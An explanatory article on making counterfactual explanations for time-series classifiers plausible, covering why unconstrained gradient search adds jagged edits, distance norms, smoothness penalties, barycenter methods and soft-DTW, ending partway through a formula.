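# Plausible counterfactual explanations for time-series classifiers: why gradient search adds noise and how other methods avoid it

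## What makes a counterfactual time series plausible?

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a machine-learning model to reach another decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a bank loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. For a model that classifies time series, such as heartbeats or daily power demand, the explanation is an edited copy of the original series that the model puts in a different class. A reader can overlay the two curves to see which change was enough to alter the decision.

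A counterfactual time series is useful only if it looks like something the real source, such as a heart or a power grid, could have produced. Programs that search for counterfactuals often return curves that do not meet this condition. Researchers call this quality plausibility, but they use the word for several different requirements.

### A heartbeat, a classifier and an edit

A time series is a list of numbers measured at equal intervals, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T). One example is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. In ECG200, a widely used test dataset, each series is a single heartbeat with T = 96 values. RDocumentation's *ecg200* lists 200 such beats, 133 normal and 67 labelled as myocardial infarction (heart attack). When a series has several channels, such as a hospital monitor's recording from many electrodes at once, each x_t is a list of numbers.

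A classifier f takes a series x, such as a heartbeat, and returns one probability per class, say 0.9 for normal and 0.1 for infarction (heart attack). It predicts the class with the highest probability. A counterfactual x′ is an edited version of x meant to receive the other prediction, and the edit is the point-by-point difference δ = x′ − x. In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) show a normal heartbeat overlaid with a version that the classifier classifies as an infarction. They suggest telling a cardiologist that if patients' signals change to the second profile, "then they are experiencing an infarction". That claim is too strong because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only what the model would predict, which need not match reality.

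Four properties recur in this literature. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the predicted class. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) counts any change of class as a success. With twelve classes, this is a weaker test than requiring the intended class, though the two tests are the same when there are only two classes.

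Proximity is closeness to the original. Three distances are common:

- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_T|, the total change
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_T²), the ordinary Euclidean distance
- L∞ = the largest |δ_t|, the biggest change at any one point

They rank edits differently, as three made-up edits to a 96-point beat show.

| Edit | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
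| Nine points move by 1 each | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| All 96 points move by 0.1 each | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

The first edit is smallest under L1, while the third is smallest under L2 and L∞. None of these norms depends on the order of the points. Raising nine neighboring values by 1 gives the same L1, L2 and L∞ as alternately raising and lowering them by 1, although one edit is a flat bump and the other a sawtooth.

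Dynamic time warping (DTW) does depend on order. Euclidean distance compares the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on. DTW lets one value match several in the other series, provided that the matching starts at both first points, ends at both last points and never runs backward in time. It uses the permitted matching with the smallest total difference, usually measured as the sum of squared differences. For example, the series (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) contain the same pulse one step apart. They differ at two points, and their Euclidean (L2) distance is about 1.41. DTW matches the first two zeros of the first series with the first zero of the second, the 1 with the 1, and the last zero of the first with the last two zeros of the second. All the matched values are equal, so the DTW distance is 0.

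Users of dynamic time warping (DTW) often cap how far apart in time two matched points may lie. A cap of zero gives the Euclidean distance, and Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) advise in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that most problems need a cap of no more than 20% of the series length. This flexibility is mostly useful for heartbeats, since a spike that comes one sample late is still the same spike, but DTW hides the delay when the delay is itself the symptom.

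Sparsity carries over least well from tabular data. There it means changing few columns, and Delaney and colleagues cite a psychological argument for changing at most two. Changing two isolated points out of 96 would make a strange heartbeat, so for time series they ask for one contiguous stretch of changes instead. Kostrzewa and colleagues report L1 as sparsity, but L1 is a looser measure. The third edit in the table changes every point of the beat, yet its L1 is hardly larger than that of the second edit, which changes nine points.

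The fourth property is plausibility, or how much the counterfactual looks like a series the real process could have produced, preferably one in the target class.

### Why checking each value is not enough

Searches over tables also return impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the search returned 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. They could fix this column by column, by restricting race to its two valid values and measuring distance in each column relative to its spread. The grade averages then stayed in a normal range.

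The same repair does little for a heartbeat. Suppose an edit changes three successive values from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 to 0.2, 2.5, 0.4. If the main spike of an ordinary beat reaches 2.5, the new value passes any range check, but a heart doesn't produce that sequence at that point in the beat. Raising the neighboring values to make the jump believable would give the beat a second spike, which would require further changes after it. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an ECG with an abrupt peak as its example of what simple methods get wrong. The same problem arises with the supercomputer performance counters studied in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020), because the hardware limits how fast a counter can change as well as how high it can go.

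Columns in a table can also depend on each other. Wachter and colleagues mention that a change of income may need a change of career to be realistic. A bank could write down the few links that matter in a loan application, but hardly anyone can list the rules for a time series, where every value depends on its neighbors and often on values a beat or a day away. Writing such rules for ECG200 would be impossible because the length of a time step is unknown, according to RDocumentation. The archive that distributes the data also rescales its series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there are no millivolt values to compare with physiology. A counterfactual heartbeat can therefore only be judged by comparing it with other heartbeats.

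### Three demands under one word

Kostrzewa and colleagues write that a good counterfactual must stay consistent with the "realistic structure of the original sequence". They also define plausibility as fit to the distribution of the target class, which is a separate requirement. Complaints about spikes and jitter imply a third requirement.

Local smoothness means that no step between neighboring points is larger or more erratic than the steps in real recordings. It is easy to measure but does not guarantee plausibility, because a single slow hump in place of the heartbeat is perfectly smooth. A rule against jumps would also reject some real recordings. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) reports days in a dataset of household electrical devices on which the series takes only two values, on and off. A counterfactual should instead be about as rough as real signals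 of its kind, which for a healthy heartbeat includes one very steep spike.

Resemblance to the target class is a stricter requirement. If the prediction changes from normal to infarction, the curve should look like the infarction beats in the data. Without this requirement, the counterfactual with the smallest change may be a beat that any cardiologist would still call normal, altered too slightly to notice but enough to change the classifier's prediction. Delaney and colleagues report that many authors treat proximity as a good proxy for plausibility. Their own examples include counterfactuals that are very close to the original but outside the data distribution, so proximity alone does not establish plausibility.

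Plausibility also depends on long-range structure, meaning trend, seasonality and rhythm. A single 96-point heartbeat has little of this structure, but a minute of ECG has a regular pulse and a baseline that drifts with the patient's breathing. If a real infarction beat is pasted into that minute half a beat too early and its edges are blended, the result is smooth and each beat resembles a recorded one, but the rhythm is wrong.

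A counterfactual sometimes cannot both resemble the target class and keep the long-range structure of the original. For example, the ItalyPowerDemand dataset contains daily electricity curves in two classes, October to March and April to September. A counterfactual that keeps the winter shape of the original cannot resemble a summer day. It therefore makes sense to preserve only structure that does not define the class, and someone has to decide which structure that is.

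### Real series as the standard

Most researchers working on the problem treat each beat as a point in a space with 96 dimensions, one per value. If every value could take only ten levels, that space would hold 10⁹⁶ series, and only a tiny fraction of them would be real heartbeats. The small region where real series lie is called the data manifold, and a counterfactual is implausible if it lies outside that region. Wachter and colleagues raised this concern about images in 2017. They warned that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the starting point.

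A counterfactual on the data manifold will not be rough, and if it lies on the target-class part of the manifold, it will also resemble series from that class. However, it may still lose the trend of the original series.

The manifold is known only through a sample, which for ECG200 is 100 training beats. Some researchers fit an outlier detector, a model that flags unusual series, to this sample. Another common tool is the nearest unlike neighbor, the training series from another class that is closest to the input. For a normal beat, it is the most similar recorded infarction beat. The neighbor is plausible because it was actually observed, and it is a valid counterfactual if the classifier labels it correctly. However, it usually differs from the original at almost every time step. Delaney and colleagues use it as a baseline, dividing the distance from the original to the counterfactual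 by the distance from the original to its nearest unlike neighbor. A ratio below 1 means that the counterfactual is closer to the original than that real example is.

Most of the samples come from the UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive, which opened in 2002 with 16 datasets and has held 128 since 2018. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, which makes results easy to reproduce. Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive, conceded that they had documented the data's origins poorly and that the selection leaned toward their own interests and toward data that were easy to make.

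In their 2026 audit, Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 datasets in the archive to their sources and found only 38 that are real prediction tasks on data measured over time. Another 49 are not temporal; they hold, for instance, outlines of leaves or light spectra of food samples. Of the five datasets on which Delaney and colleagues tested their method, only ECG200 is among the 38. For GunPoint, the archive's curators filmed two actors drawing a gun or pointing a finger. CBF is simulated, Coffee consists of spectra, and Chinatown labels pedestrian counts as weekday or weekend.

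All 200 heartbeats in ECG200 come from one recording of one patient. A counterfactual that resembles them is therefore plausible for that patient during that recording, but not necessarily as a heartbeat in general. ECG5000, another popular heartbeat dataset, also comes from a single patient, and software rather than clinicians assigned its labels.

### From loan tables to heartbeats, 2017 to 2020

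Wachter and colleagues gave the field its definition of a counterfactual explanation and its basic method, a numerical search that balances changing the prediction against staying close to the original input. They wrote for people subject to automated decisions, and their worked examples used tabular data.

A year later, Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues (2018) posed the problem for time series in *Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations*. One of their opening examples changes an abnormal heartbeat into one that the classifier labels normal. Their classifier was a random shapelet forest, a collection of decision trees in which each branch tests whether a short characteristic shape occurs in the series. Their algorithms push parts of the series toward some of these shapes and away from others until the trees' majority vote changes. They proved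 that finding the smallest such change is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. They defined the problem as reaching a target class with the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, and did not require the result to be realistic.

Plausibility became a central requirement in 2020. Ates and colleagues wanted to explain diagnoses of supercomputer faults based on as many as 199 channels per machine. Because they judged realistic synthetic channels too hard to generate, they swapped in whole channels from a real training run of the target class, aiming to replace three or fewer. Every channel in the result is real, though the combination may never have occurred. Delaney and colleagues worked on single-channel series and copied a stretch of the nearest unlike neighbor into the original. According to the survey by Schlegel and Seidl, the first methods that search in a compressed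 representation of the series, Latent-CF and LASTS, also date from 2020. By 2026, the survey's table listed more than twenty methods in six families.

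## Why does gradient search add small oscillations to the whole series?

The oldest method in the survey's table is one of the simplest. It gives each candidate counterfactual a single number, the loss, and changes the raw values of the series step by step to reduce it. If the loss contains only a class-change term and a distance term, this is unconstrained gradient search. It often adds small, jagged changes along the whole series. The jaggedness comes from the classifier's gradient, and the distance term does not discourage it.

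### The Wachter loss and one step of descent

Wachter and colleagues score a candidate x′ with the loss

L(x′) = λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class, y′ is the desired probability, such as 1, and d is a distance. The weight λ sets how much the class change matters relative to the distance. The search finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. When Delaney and colleagues ran this method as a baseline, they started at λ = 0.1 and stopped once the target class had a probability of at least 0.5.

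Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at every time point. Let g_t be the slope of f at time t, meaning how fast the target probability rises as x′_t increases. One step of size η replaces each x′_t by

x′_t − η · [2λ(f(x′) − y′) · g_t + ∂d/∂x′_t]

Suppose that the search starts from the original series and that d is the squared L2 distance. The slope of d is then 2(x′_t − x_t), which is zero at the start, so the first edit is

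δ_t = 2ηλ(y′ − f(x)) · g_t

The factor multiplying g_t is the same at every time point. With f(x) = 0.1, y′ = 1, λ = 1 and η = 0.5, it is 0.9. Three neighboring points with g_t values of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01 then move by 0.018, −0.027 and 0.009. The first edit is a rescaled copy of the gradient, so every point with a nonzero gradient moves.

In later steps, the distance term pulls each point back toward its original value, regardless of the changes to neighboring points. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms ignore the order of the points, so only the classifier can link neighbors, and it wasn't trained to produce smooth gradients.

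With an L1 distance, points with small gradients keep their original values. The slope of |δ_t| is +1 or −1 however small δ_t is, so a point moves only if 2λ(y′ − f(x′)) · |g_t| exceeds 1. Wachter and colleagues recommended a weighted L1 distance because it tends to change few variables.

Wachter and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, and they thought the choice of optimizer mattered little. The choice matters more when a search stops as soon as the class changes, because the edit then depends on the path the search took. Adam's first step moves every point with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, up or down, so points with almost no influence on the prediction move as far as the most influential ones. Wachter and colleagues also started each run from different random values, which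 are jagged too, and a search that stops early may leave some of them in the result.

### Fast and slow edits cost the same

The discrete Fourier transform breaks an edit into waves that complete k = 0, 1, 2, … cycles over the length of the series. The number Δ_k gives the strength and timing of wave k. Parseval's theorem states that

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_T² = (1/T) · (|Δ₀|² + |Δ₁|² + … + |Δ_{T−1}|²)

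The left side is the squared L2 distance, also called the energy of the edit. The right side adds up the energies of the waves, weighting every frequency equally. This is why the flat bump and the sawtooth described earlier had the same L2 norm. Likewise, a constant shift of 0.1 has the same energy as alternately adding and subtracting 0.1, which is the fastest oscillation a series can contain.

Real signals have more energy at some frequencies than at others. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) report in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* that their recordings of spoken words and of the electrical emissions of household devices consist mostly of low frequencies. An edit with half its energy in fast oscillation looks wrong in such data, but its L2 distance is no larger than that of a smooth edit with the same total energy.

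In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that people judge a curve by its overall shape, while L1, L2 and similar norms add up changes value by value. When they plotted two nearly identical arrays as gray-scale images and as line curves, the small differences stood out much more in the curves. They replaced the norm with the variance of the edit's successive differences, δ_t − δ_{t−1}. This variance is 0 for the constant shift of 0.1 and 0.04 for the alternating edit, although both edits have the same L2 norm.

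### A classifier with 100 weights

A small linear classifier shows the effect of these distances. It computes a score by multiplying each of 100 values by a weight and adding the results, and the score must rise by 1.9 to change the class. The weights alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, except at ten adjacent points, where an extra 0.3 makes them alternate between 0.4 and 0.2.

The ten-point stretch represents a real feature, such as a raised segment of a heartbeat. The alternation is a quirk that would be hard to notice in normal use, because on a slowly varying series the +0.1 and −0.1 terms of neighboring points nearly cancel and barely affect the score or the classifier's accuracy.

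The smallest edit that raises the score, measured by L2 norm, is proportional to the weights. The squared weights add up to 90 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.9, so here the edit equals the weights. It changes all 100 points and has a norm of √1.9 ≈ 1.38. The alternating part contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 of the squared norm, or 53%.

With the squared L2 distance, increasing λ enlarges the edit without changing its shape, so the oscillations remain. The edit that minimizes the Wachter loss is the weight vector multiplied by 1.9λ / (1 + 1.9λ), which is 0.66 for λ = 1 and 0.95 for λ = 10.

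An edit with the smallest L1 norm can put the whole change on one point with the largest weight, which gives a spike of 1.9 / 0.4 = 4.75. Splitting that change among the five points with this weight gives the same L1 norm, but they are every second point of the stretch, so the result would be a row of separate spikes.

Under L∞, the smallest counterfactual edit moves every point by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the score. The absolute weights add up to 12, so each point moves by 1.9 / 12 ≈ 0.16. This gives a flat step over the ten-point stretch and a zigzag everywhere else.

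A reader would probably prefer an edit that raises the ten points together and leaves the rest unchanged. This edit must raise each point by 0.63, which gives it an L2 norm of 2.00.

| Edit | Points moved | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest under L2 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Smallest under L1 | 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Smallest under L∞ | 100 | 15.8 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| Flat ten-point bump | 10 | 6.33 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

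The flat bump is not the smallest edit under any of the three norms, and under L2 it is 45% larger than the jagged edit. The jagged edit is the true minimum of the loss, so a better optimizer would still not find the flat bump.

The distance being minimized determines the form of the artifact. L2 gives a faint oscillation over the whole series, L1 gives isolated spikes, and L∞ gives steps of equal height. Delaney and colleagues' baseline fits this pattern. It minimized an L1-type distance and produced erratic spikes, even though its search used no gradients.

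### Sawteeth and square waves in adversarial attacks

Much of the evidence about such artifacts comes from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input, meant to go unnoticed, that make a classifier err. Counterfactual search also looks for a small edit that changes the predicted class, although people are meant to see that edit. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) extended the research on attacks from images to time series, with a heartbeat series as one of its examples.

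That example uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the gradient of the classifier's training loss, keeps only its signs and moves every point by the same amount ε. For a linear classifier, this is the smallest L∞ edit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and keeps every point within ε of its original value.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) used PGD to attack a 13-layer network that classifies heart rhythms. The attacked ECGs contained square waves that no heart would produce. Two clinical specialists compared 100 attacked recordings with their originals and correctly identified the attacked one 95% of the time on average.

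*SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the artifact as a sawtooth pattern with very sharp peaks, while *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports mostly low-frequency square waves. Both can be right, because a sign-based edit has the same magnitude at every sample and its frequency depends only on how often the gradient changes sign. The edit is a square wave if the sign holds for many samples in a row and a sawtooth if it flips at every sample.

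Gu and colleagues also state as a theorem that, for equal L2 norms, following the gradient itself adds less low-frequency content than following its signs. This cannot hold for every classifier. In the 100-weight example, the slow ten-point bump makes up 47% of the gradient edit's energy but only 10% of the sign edit's. Their example from a heart dataset does show the pattern they describe, since the sign method produces square waves and their own method produces a signal that oscillates more. They prefer the oscillation because they consider it harder to see.

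Smooth edits can also change the class. Han and colleagues averaged each point of the edit with its neighbors, using bell-shaped weights of several widths, and searched only among these smoothed edits. They still changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. With these smoothed edits, the specialists picked out the attacked recording 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues used their smoothness measure in place of a norm and succeeded in 99.9% of their attacks.

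Dong and colleagues describe an earlier attack, the Smooth Gradient Method, that penalizes differences between neighboring points of the edit. The method produces smoother noise but changes the class less often.

Han and colleagues' smooth edits would also make poor counterfactuals, because the edited curves did not resemble the class that the network now predicted. The specialists judged that, on average, 246.5 of 250 attacked recordings still belonged to the same class as their originals.

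### How deep networks produce jagged gradients

The alternation in the 100-weight example was built in, but in a deep network the layers between input and output can create one. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the series and computes a weighted sum at each position. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing slopes backward through the same filters. For each input point, it takes every weighted sum that included the point, multiplies the slope for that sum by the point's weight in it, and adds the results.

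The stride is the number of points the filter moves at each step. Take a filter that averages three neighboring points, with weights of 1/3 each, and suppose all its outputs count equally. With a stride of 1, every point away from the ends contributes to three outputs, so its gradient is 1. With a stride of 2, points alternate between contributing to two outputs and to one, so the gradient alternates between 2/3 and 1/3. Even a filter that only averages can therefore add the fastest possible oscillation to the gradient.

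Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a two-dimensional version in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. They apply a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of 2 to a uniform 16 × 16 image. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so in every 2 × 2 block three pixels receive a gradient of 1 and the fourth receives −1, which makes a regular grid pattern. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that with a 1 × 1 filter and a stride of 2, only a quarter of the pixels receive any gradient, which adds noise when gradient descent is used to reconstruct an input. On a time series, the same stride would leave half the points with no gradient.

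Max-pooling has a similar effect. It divides its input into short windows and keeps only the largest value in each, so only that value receives a gradient during backpropagation. Average-pooling spreads the gradient over the whole window.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequency spectra of gradients in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. High-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training. When the researchers replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients had clearly less high-frequency content.

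They also tested how well the gradient predicts the change in the network's output after a small change to the image. A gradient without its high frequencies predicted this almost as well as the full gradient. Much of the fine pattern is therefore of little use for predicting how the network responds to such changes, but an unconstrained search still follows it.

Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the layers that had a stride of 2 with trained layers that downsample smoothly. The gradients inside the network became less noisy, while accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 73.29% to 73.12% for one network and from 76.15% to 76.05% for another. The grid pattern was evidently not necessary for the networks to classify well.

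The pattern may still reflect how the original networks work. In one test, the researchers deleted pixels in order of their estimated importance and measured how quickly the prediction score fell. The smoother maps did worse, possibly because the original network depends more on some pixels than on their neighbors. If so, an edit that follows the pattern could be faithful to the model but look unlike any real input.

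These measurements all come from images and may not carry over to every time-series classifier. The network in Delaney and colleagues' experiments has three convolutional layers followed by an average over the whole series. It has no max-pooling, and in its standard form all its filters have a stride of 1.

If such a network were linear, every point away from the ends would have the same gradient. The variation must come from the ReLU functions between the layers, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. During backpropagation, they block the gradient wherever the value was negative, so the gradient switches on and off along the series. Filters that compare neighboring points then sharpen these jumps. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) turns a constant gradient into 0 but makes an alternating one four times as large. Gradients can therefore be jagged even without strides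 or max-pooling, though this reasoning alone is not enough to tell how strong the effect is in practice.

### Why the gradient points off the data manifold

Training is another cause, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Plain gradient descent changes the classifier's weights only by adding multiples of the training series. The GunPoint dataset has 50 training series of 150 values each. These series span at most 50 directions, so in at least 100 of the 150 directions, the weights keep the random values they had before training.

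These leftover weights do not affect the classifier's output on the training series, which have no component in those directions. But they are part of the gradient, which for a linear classifier is the list of weights, so a search that follows the gradient changes the series partly in those directions. A penalty on large weights during training would shrink the leftover weights.

Deep networks are more complicated, but they have the same gap. Training shapes the classifier's output on and near the data manifold but does little to constrain how the output changes as a series moves away from it. The gradient usually has one component along the manifold and another that points off it. If real heartbeats of 96 values varied in only ten independent ways, and the gradient were equally large in all directions, 86/96 of its energy, or about 90%, would point off the manifold.

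When real series mostly change slowly, many of the directions off the manifold are fast oscillations, so edits that leave it often look like noise. A smooth edit can also leave the manifold. Schlegel and Seidl describe a gradient-based counterfactual from the FordA dataset of engine recordings that moves nearly the whole series slightly downward. A shifted copy contains no new oscillation, but it cannot be one of the archive's rescaled series because those have a mean of 0.

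### What researchers have measured on time series

Schlegel and Seidl report that unconstrained optimization may modify over 70% of the time points, though by very small amounts. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of candidate edits and keeps the best, changed as little as 10%. These figures fit the argument above, but the survey does not give the datasets or the smallest change counted as a modification.

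The result can depend on that threshold. In the 100-weight example, the smallest L2 edit moves 90 points by 0.1 and the other ten by 0.2 or 0.4. If any change counts, this edit modifies 100% of the series, but if only changes above 0.15 count, it modifies 10%. Some evolutionary methods allow changes only in a few contiguous stretches, so the comparison is also not purely between gradient and evolutionary search.

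A count of modified points also cannot show whether an edit oscillates, since a constant shift modifies every point too. Detecting oscillations would require the edit's frequency spectrum. Schlegel and Seidl write that unconstrained gradient methods can introduce "subtle oscillations" across the entire sequence. Their software library includes a measure of spectral consistency, but they report no values for it. No published work appears to have measured the frequency spectrum of counterfactual edits made by gradient search on time series.

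The closest measurement comes from Coda and colleagues' work on adversarial attacks. They compared the spectra of original and attacked one-second recordings of spoken commands. FGSM and another standard attack, which adds the same perturbation to every input, both introduced high frequencies that the original recordings lacked.

Coda and colleagues then tested how much the attacks depended on those frequencies. They set the strength of each attack so that all had about the same success rate without filtering. Next, they removed frequencies above a chosen cutoff from the recordings and used classifiers trained on data filtered the same way. The success rate of the standard attacks fell from 40% to below 20% at cutoffs of 500 Hz or lower, while an attack restricted to the frequencies of the original data stayed at 32% or higher at every cutoff.

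Much of the standard attacks' effect on speech therefore came from high frequencies, although low frequencies alone were enough for an attack to work. The classifier was an image network that received each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, so the result may differ for networks that take the raw values as input. The attacks also lacked the Wachter loss's term for closeness to the original.

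## Can a better loss function remove the artifacts?

Unconstrained gradient search returns a jagged edit because that edit minimizes its loss, so one remedy is to change the loss. Several methods still run gradient descent on the raw values but add a penalty for either roughness or distance from real series of the target class. A roughness penalty suppresses oscillations but also smooths sharp features that belong in the signal. A distance penalty avoids much of that damage, but it leads to larger edits and slower computation.

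### Penalizing the steps between neighboring points

There are two common measures of how rough a series z is:

- Squared successive differences: (z₂ − z₁)² + (z₃ − z₂)² + … + (z_T − z_{T−1})²
- Total variation: |z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + … + |z_T − z_{T−1}|

The flat nine-point bump and the sawtooth of the same height have the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but their total variation is 2 for the bump and 18 for the sawtooth. The squared differences between consecutive points add up to 2 for the bump and 34 for the sawtooth.

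The squared penalty multiplies the energy at frequency k by 4 sin²(πk/T), apart from a small correction at the ends of the series. This factor is 0 for a constant shift and 4 for the fastest oscillation.

In the smallest L2 edit for the classifier with 100 weights, an alternation of 0.1 made up 53% of the energy. Adding the edit's squared successive differences to the loss, with ten times the weight of the squared L2 distance, shrinks the alternation to about 0.007 over most of the series and roughly 0.1% of the energy. The rest of the edit is a rounded bump, 0.69 high, over the ten points that represent the real feature. The edit's L2 norm rises from 1.38 to about 2.1.

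The two penalties produce edits with different shapes. Total variation is 0.6 for either one jump of 0.6 or six steps of 0.1, so the edit can keep a few abrupt edges between flat stretches. The squared penalty is 0.36 for the jump and 0.06 for the six steps, so it smooths abrupt edges into gradual changes. Neither one penalizes a constant shift, such as the one in the FordA counterfactual, which moved nearly the whole series downward.

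### What smoothing does to a heartbeat

The penalty can apply to the edit or to the counterfactual. If it applies to the counterfactual, the sharp features of the original series also add to the loss, so the search flattens them even where they don't affect the prediction.

If the loss contains only the squared L2 distance and μ times the sum of squared differences between successive samples, a sample-to-sample alternation keeps 1/(1 + 4μ) of its height, and a spike one sample wide keeps 1/√(1 + 4μ). A penalty strong enough to remove 90% of the alternation therefore also removes 68% of the spike. The main peak of a heartbeat is usually a few samples wide and loses less, but no value of μ removes the jitter without also shrinking the peak.

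Penalizing total variation lowers the tops of peaks. In a peak with the values 0, 1, 2.5, 1, 0, lowering the top by 0.1 reduces the total variation by 0.2, while moving a point on either slope slightly doesn't change it. With a weight of 0.5 on total variation and 1 on the squared distance, the top falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and the points on the slopes stay where they were.

Penalizing the edit instead protects existing peaks, since an unchanged peak adds nothing to the edit. It doesn't help when reaching the target class means adding or removing a sharp peak, because the edit itself must then be sharp.

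A third option is to smooth the map that controls where the series changes. *Info-CELS* (2024) and *M-CELS* (2024) both penalize squared differences between neighboring values of such a map. *M-CELS* uses its map to blend in values from a real series of another class, so a smooth map can still bring in a sharp peak if that series has one.

### A smoothness penalty in practice

In *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022) add total variation to a gradient search. They explain why a detector flagged a short window of a series as anomalous by finding counterfactuals, which are versions of the window that the detector accepts as normal. Their loss combines the anomaly score, the distance from the original window and the total variation of the counterfactual. They include the last term because they assume that normal series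 are "not too rough" and are smoother than anomalous ones.

They compared this search with three alternatives. One blurs each point by an adjustable amount, guided by a smoothed map. Another ignores the anomalous values, samples continuations from a forecasting model, and keeps those the detector classifies as normal. The simplest blends the anomalous window with a flat line at the last normal value. The table gives average results for one detector, NCAD, on a collection of Yahoo series. Lower values mean a smoother counterfactual in the first column and one closer to the expected continuation in the second.

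| Method | Total variation | DTW to the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Search with total-variation penalty | 2.26 | 0.78 |
| Adjustable blur | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Forecast samples | 3.36 | 0.27 |
| Blend with a flat line | 1.32 | 1.04 |

The forecast samples were the roughest and also the closest to the forecasting model's predictions. The flat-line blends were the smoothest, but the detector still flagged 72% of them. Sulem and colleagues acknowledge that the second column favors the forecast samples, because the same model supplied both the samples and the reference. Even so, the flat-line result is a good reason not to equate smoothness with plausibility.

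The penalty did not always produce smooth results either. On KPI, a dataset of performance indicators from internet companies, counterfactuals from the penalized search had an average total variation of 31.67 with the same detector, compared with 2.42 for the forecast samples. They also stayed much closer to the anomalous windows, so they probably kept part of the original spikes.

Smoothness penalties are easy to add to existing software. Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.timeseries.counterfactual* package includes an adjustable weight on |x_t − x_{t−1}|, and the library by Schlegel and Seidl contains a similar method, TSCF. Schlegel and Seidl write that such penalties can "partially address" the incoherence of searches on raw values. That seems about right, because a penalty on differences between consecutive values carries no information about what the target class looks like.

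### TimeX and the average shape of a class

*On the Mining of Time Series Data Counterfactual Explanations using Barycenters* (Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) introduced TimeX, which supplies that information through an average series for each class. An ordinary average blurs features that occur at slightly different times. The average of the pulses (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), for example, is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half as high and twice as wide. TimeX instead uses dynamic barycenter averaging, which aligns the series with DTW before averaging the matched values, so the pulse keeps its height of 1.

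According to *Subsequence-based counterfactual explanations for time series* (Sanz Rodríguez, 2024), TimeX's loss is the Wachter loss with an L1 distance, plus a weighted distance between the counterfactual and the target class's barycenter. TimeX changes only one contiguous stretch of the series, chosen with a saliency map as the most important for the prediction. The stretch is initially 1% of the series length, and if the class does not change, TimeX repeats the search with a longer one.

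When Sanz Rodríguez tested TimeX on five UCR datasets, it changed the class for only 21% of the series in GunPoint, 17% in CBF, 16% in ECG200, 4% in Coffee and none in Chinatown. Wherever it succeeded, the stretch had grown to cover the whole series. Each attempt took between 78 and 344 seconds on average. The thesis reports that the original paper's notebook gave equally poor results, so a mistake in the new implementation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The thesis left tuning TimeX's settings to future work, and better settings might raise the success rates.

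The barycenter term also penalizes realistic shifts in timing. TimeX uses DTW to build the average, but the term compares the counterfactual with that average point by point. If a realistic peak comes two samples early, the term therefore penalizes it twice, once for the missing peak and once for the extra one.

### How soft-DTW makes alignment differentiable

Using DTW in the loss would allow for such shifts, but ordinary DTW works poorly with gradient descent. When two matchings almost tie for the smallest total distance, a tiny change in one value can switch the minimum from one to the other, and the gradient jumps.

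Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum with a soft minimum:

min^γ(a₁, …, a_n) = −γ log(e^(−a₁/γ) + … + e^(−a_n/γ))

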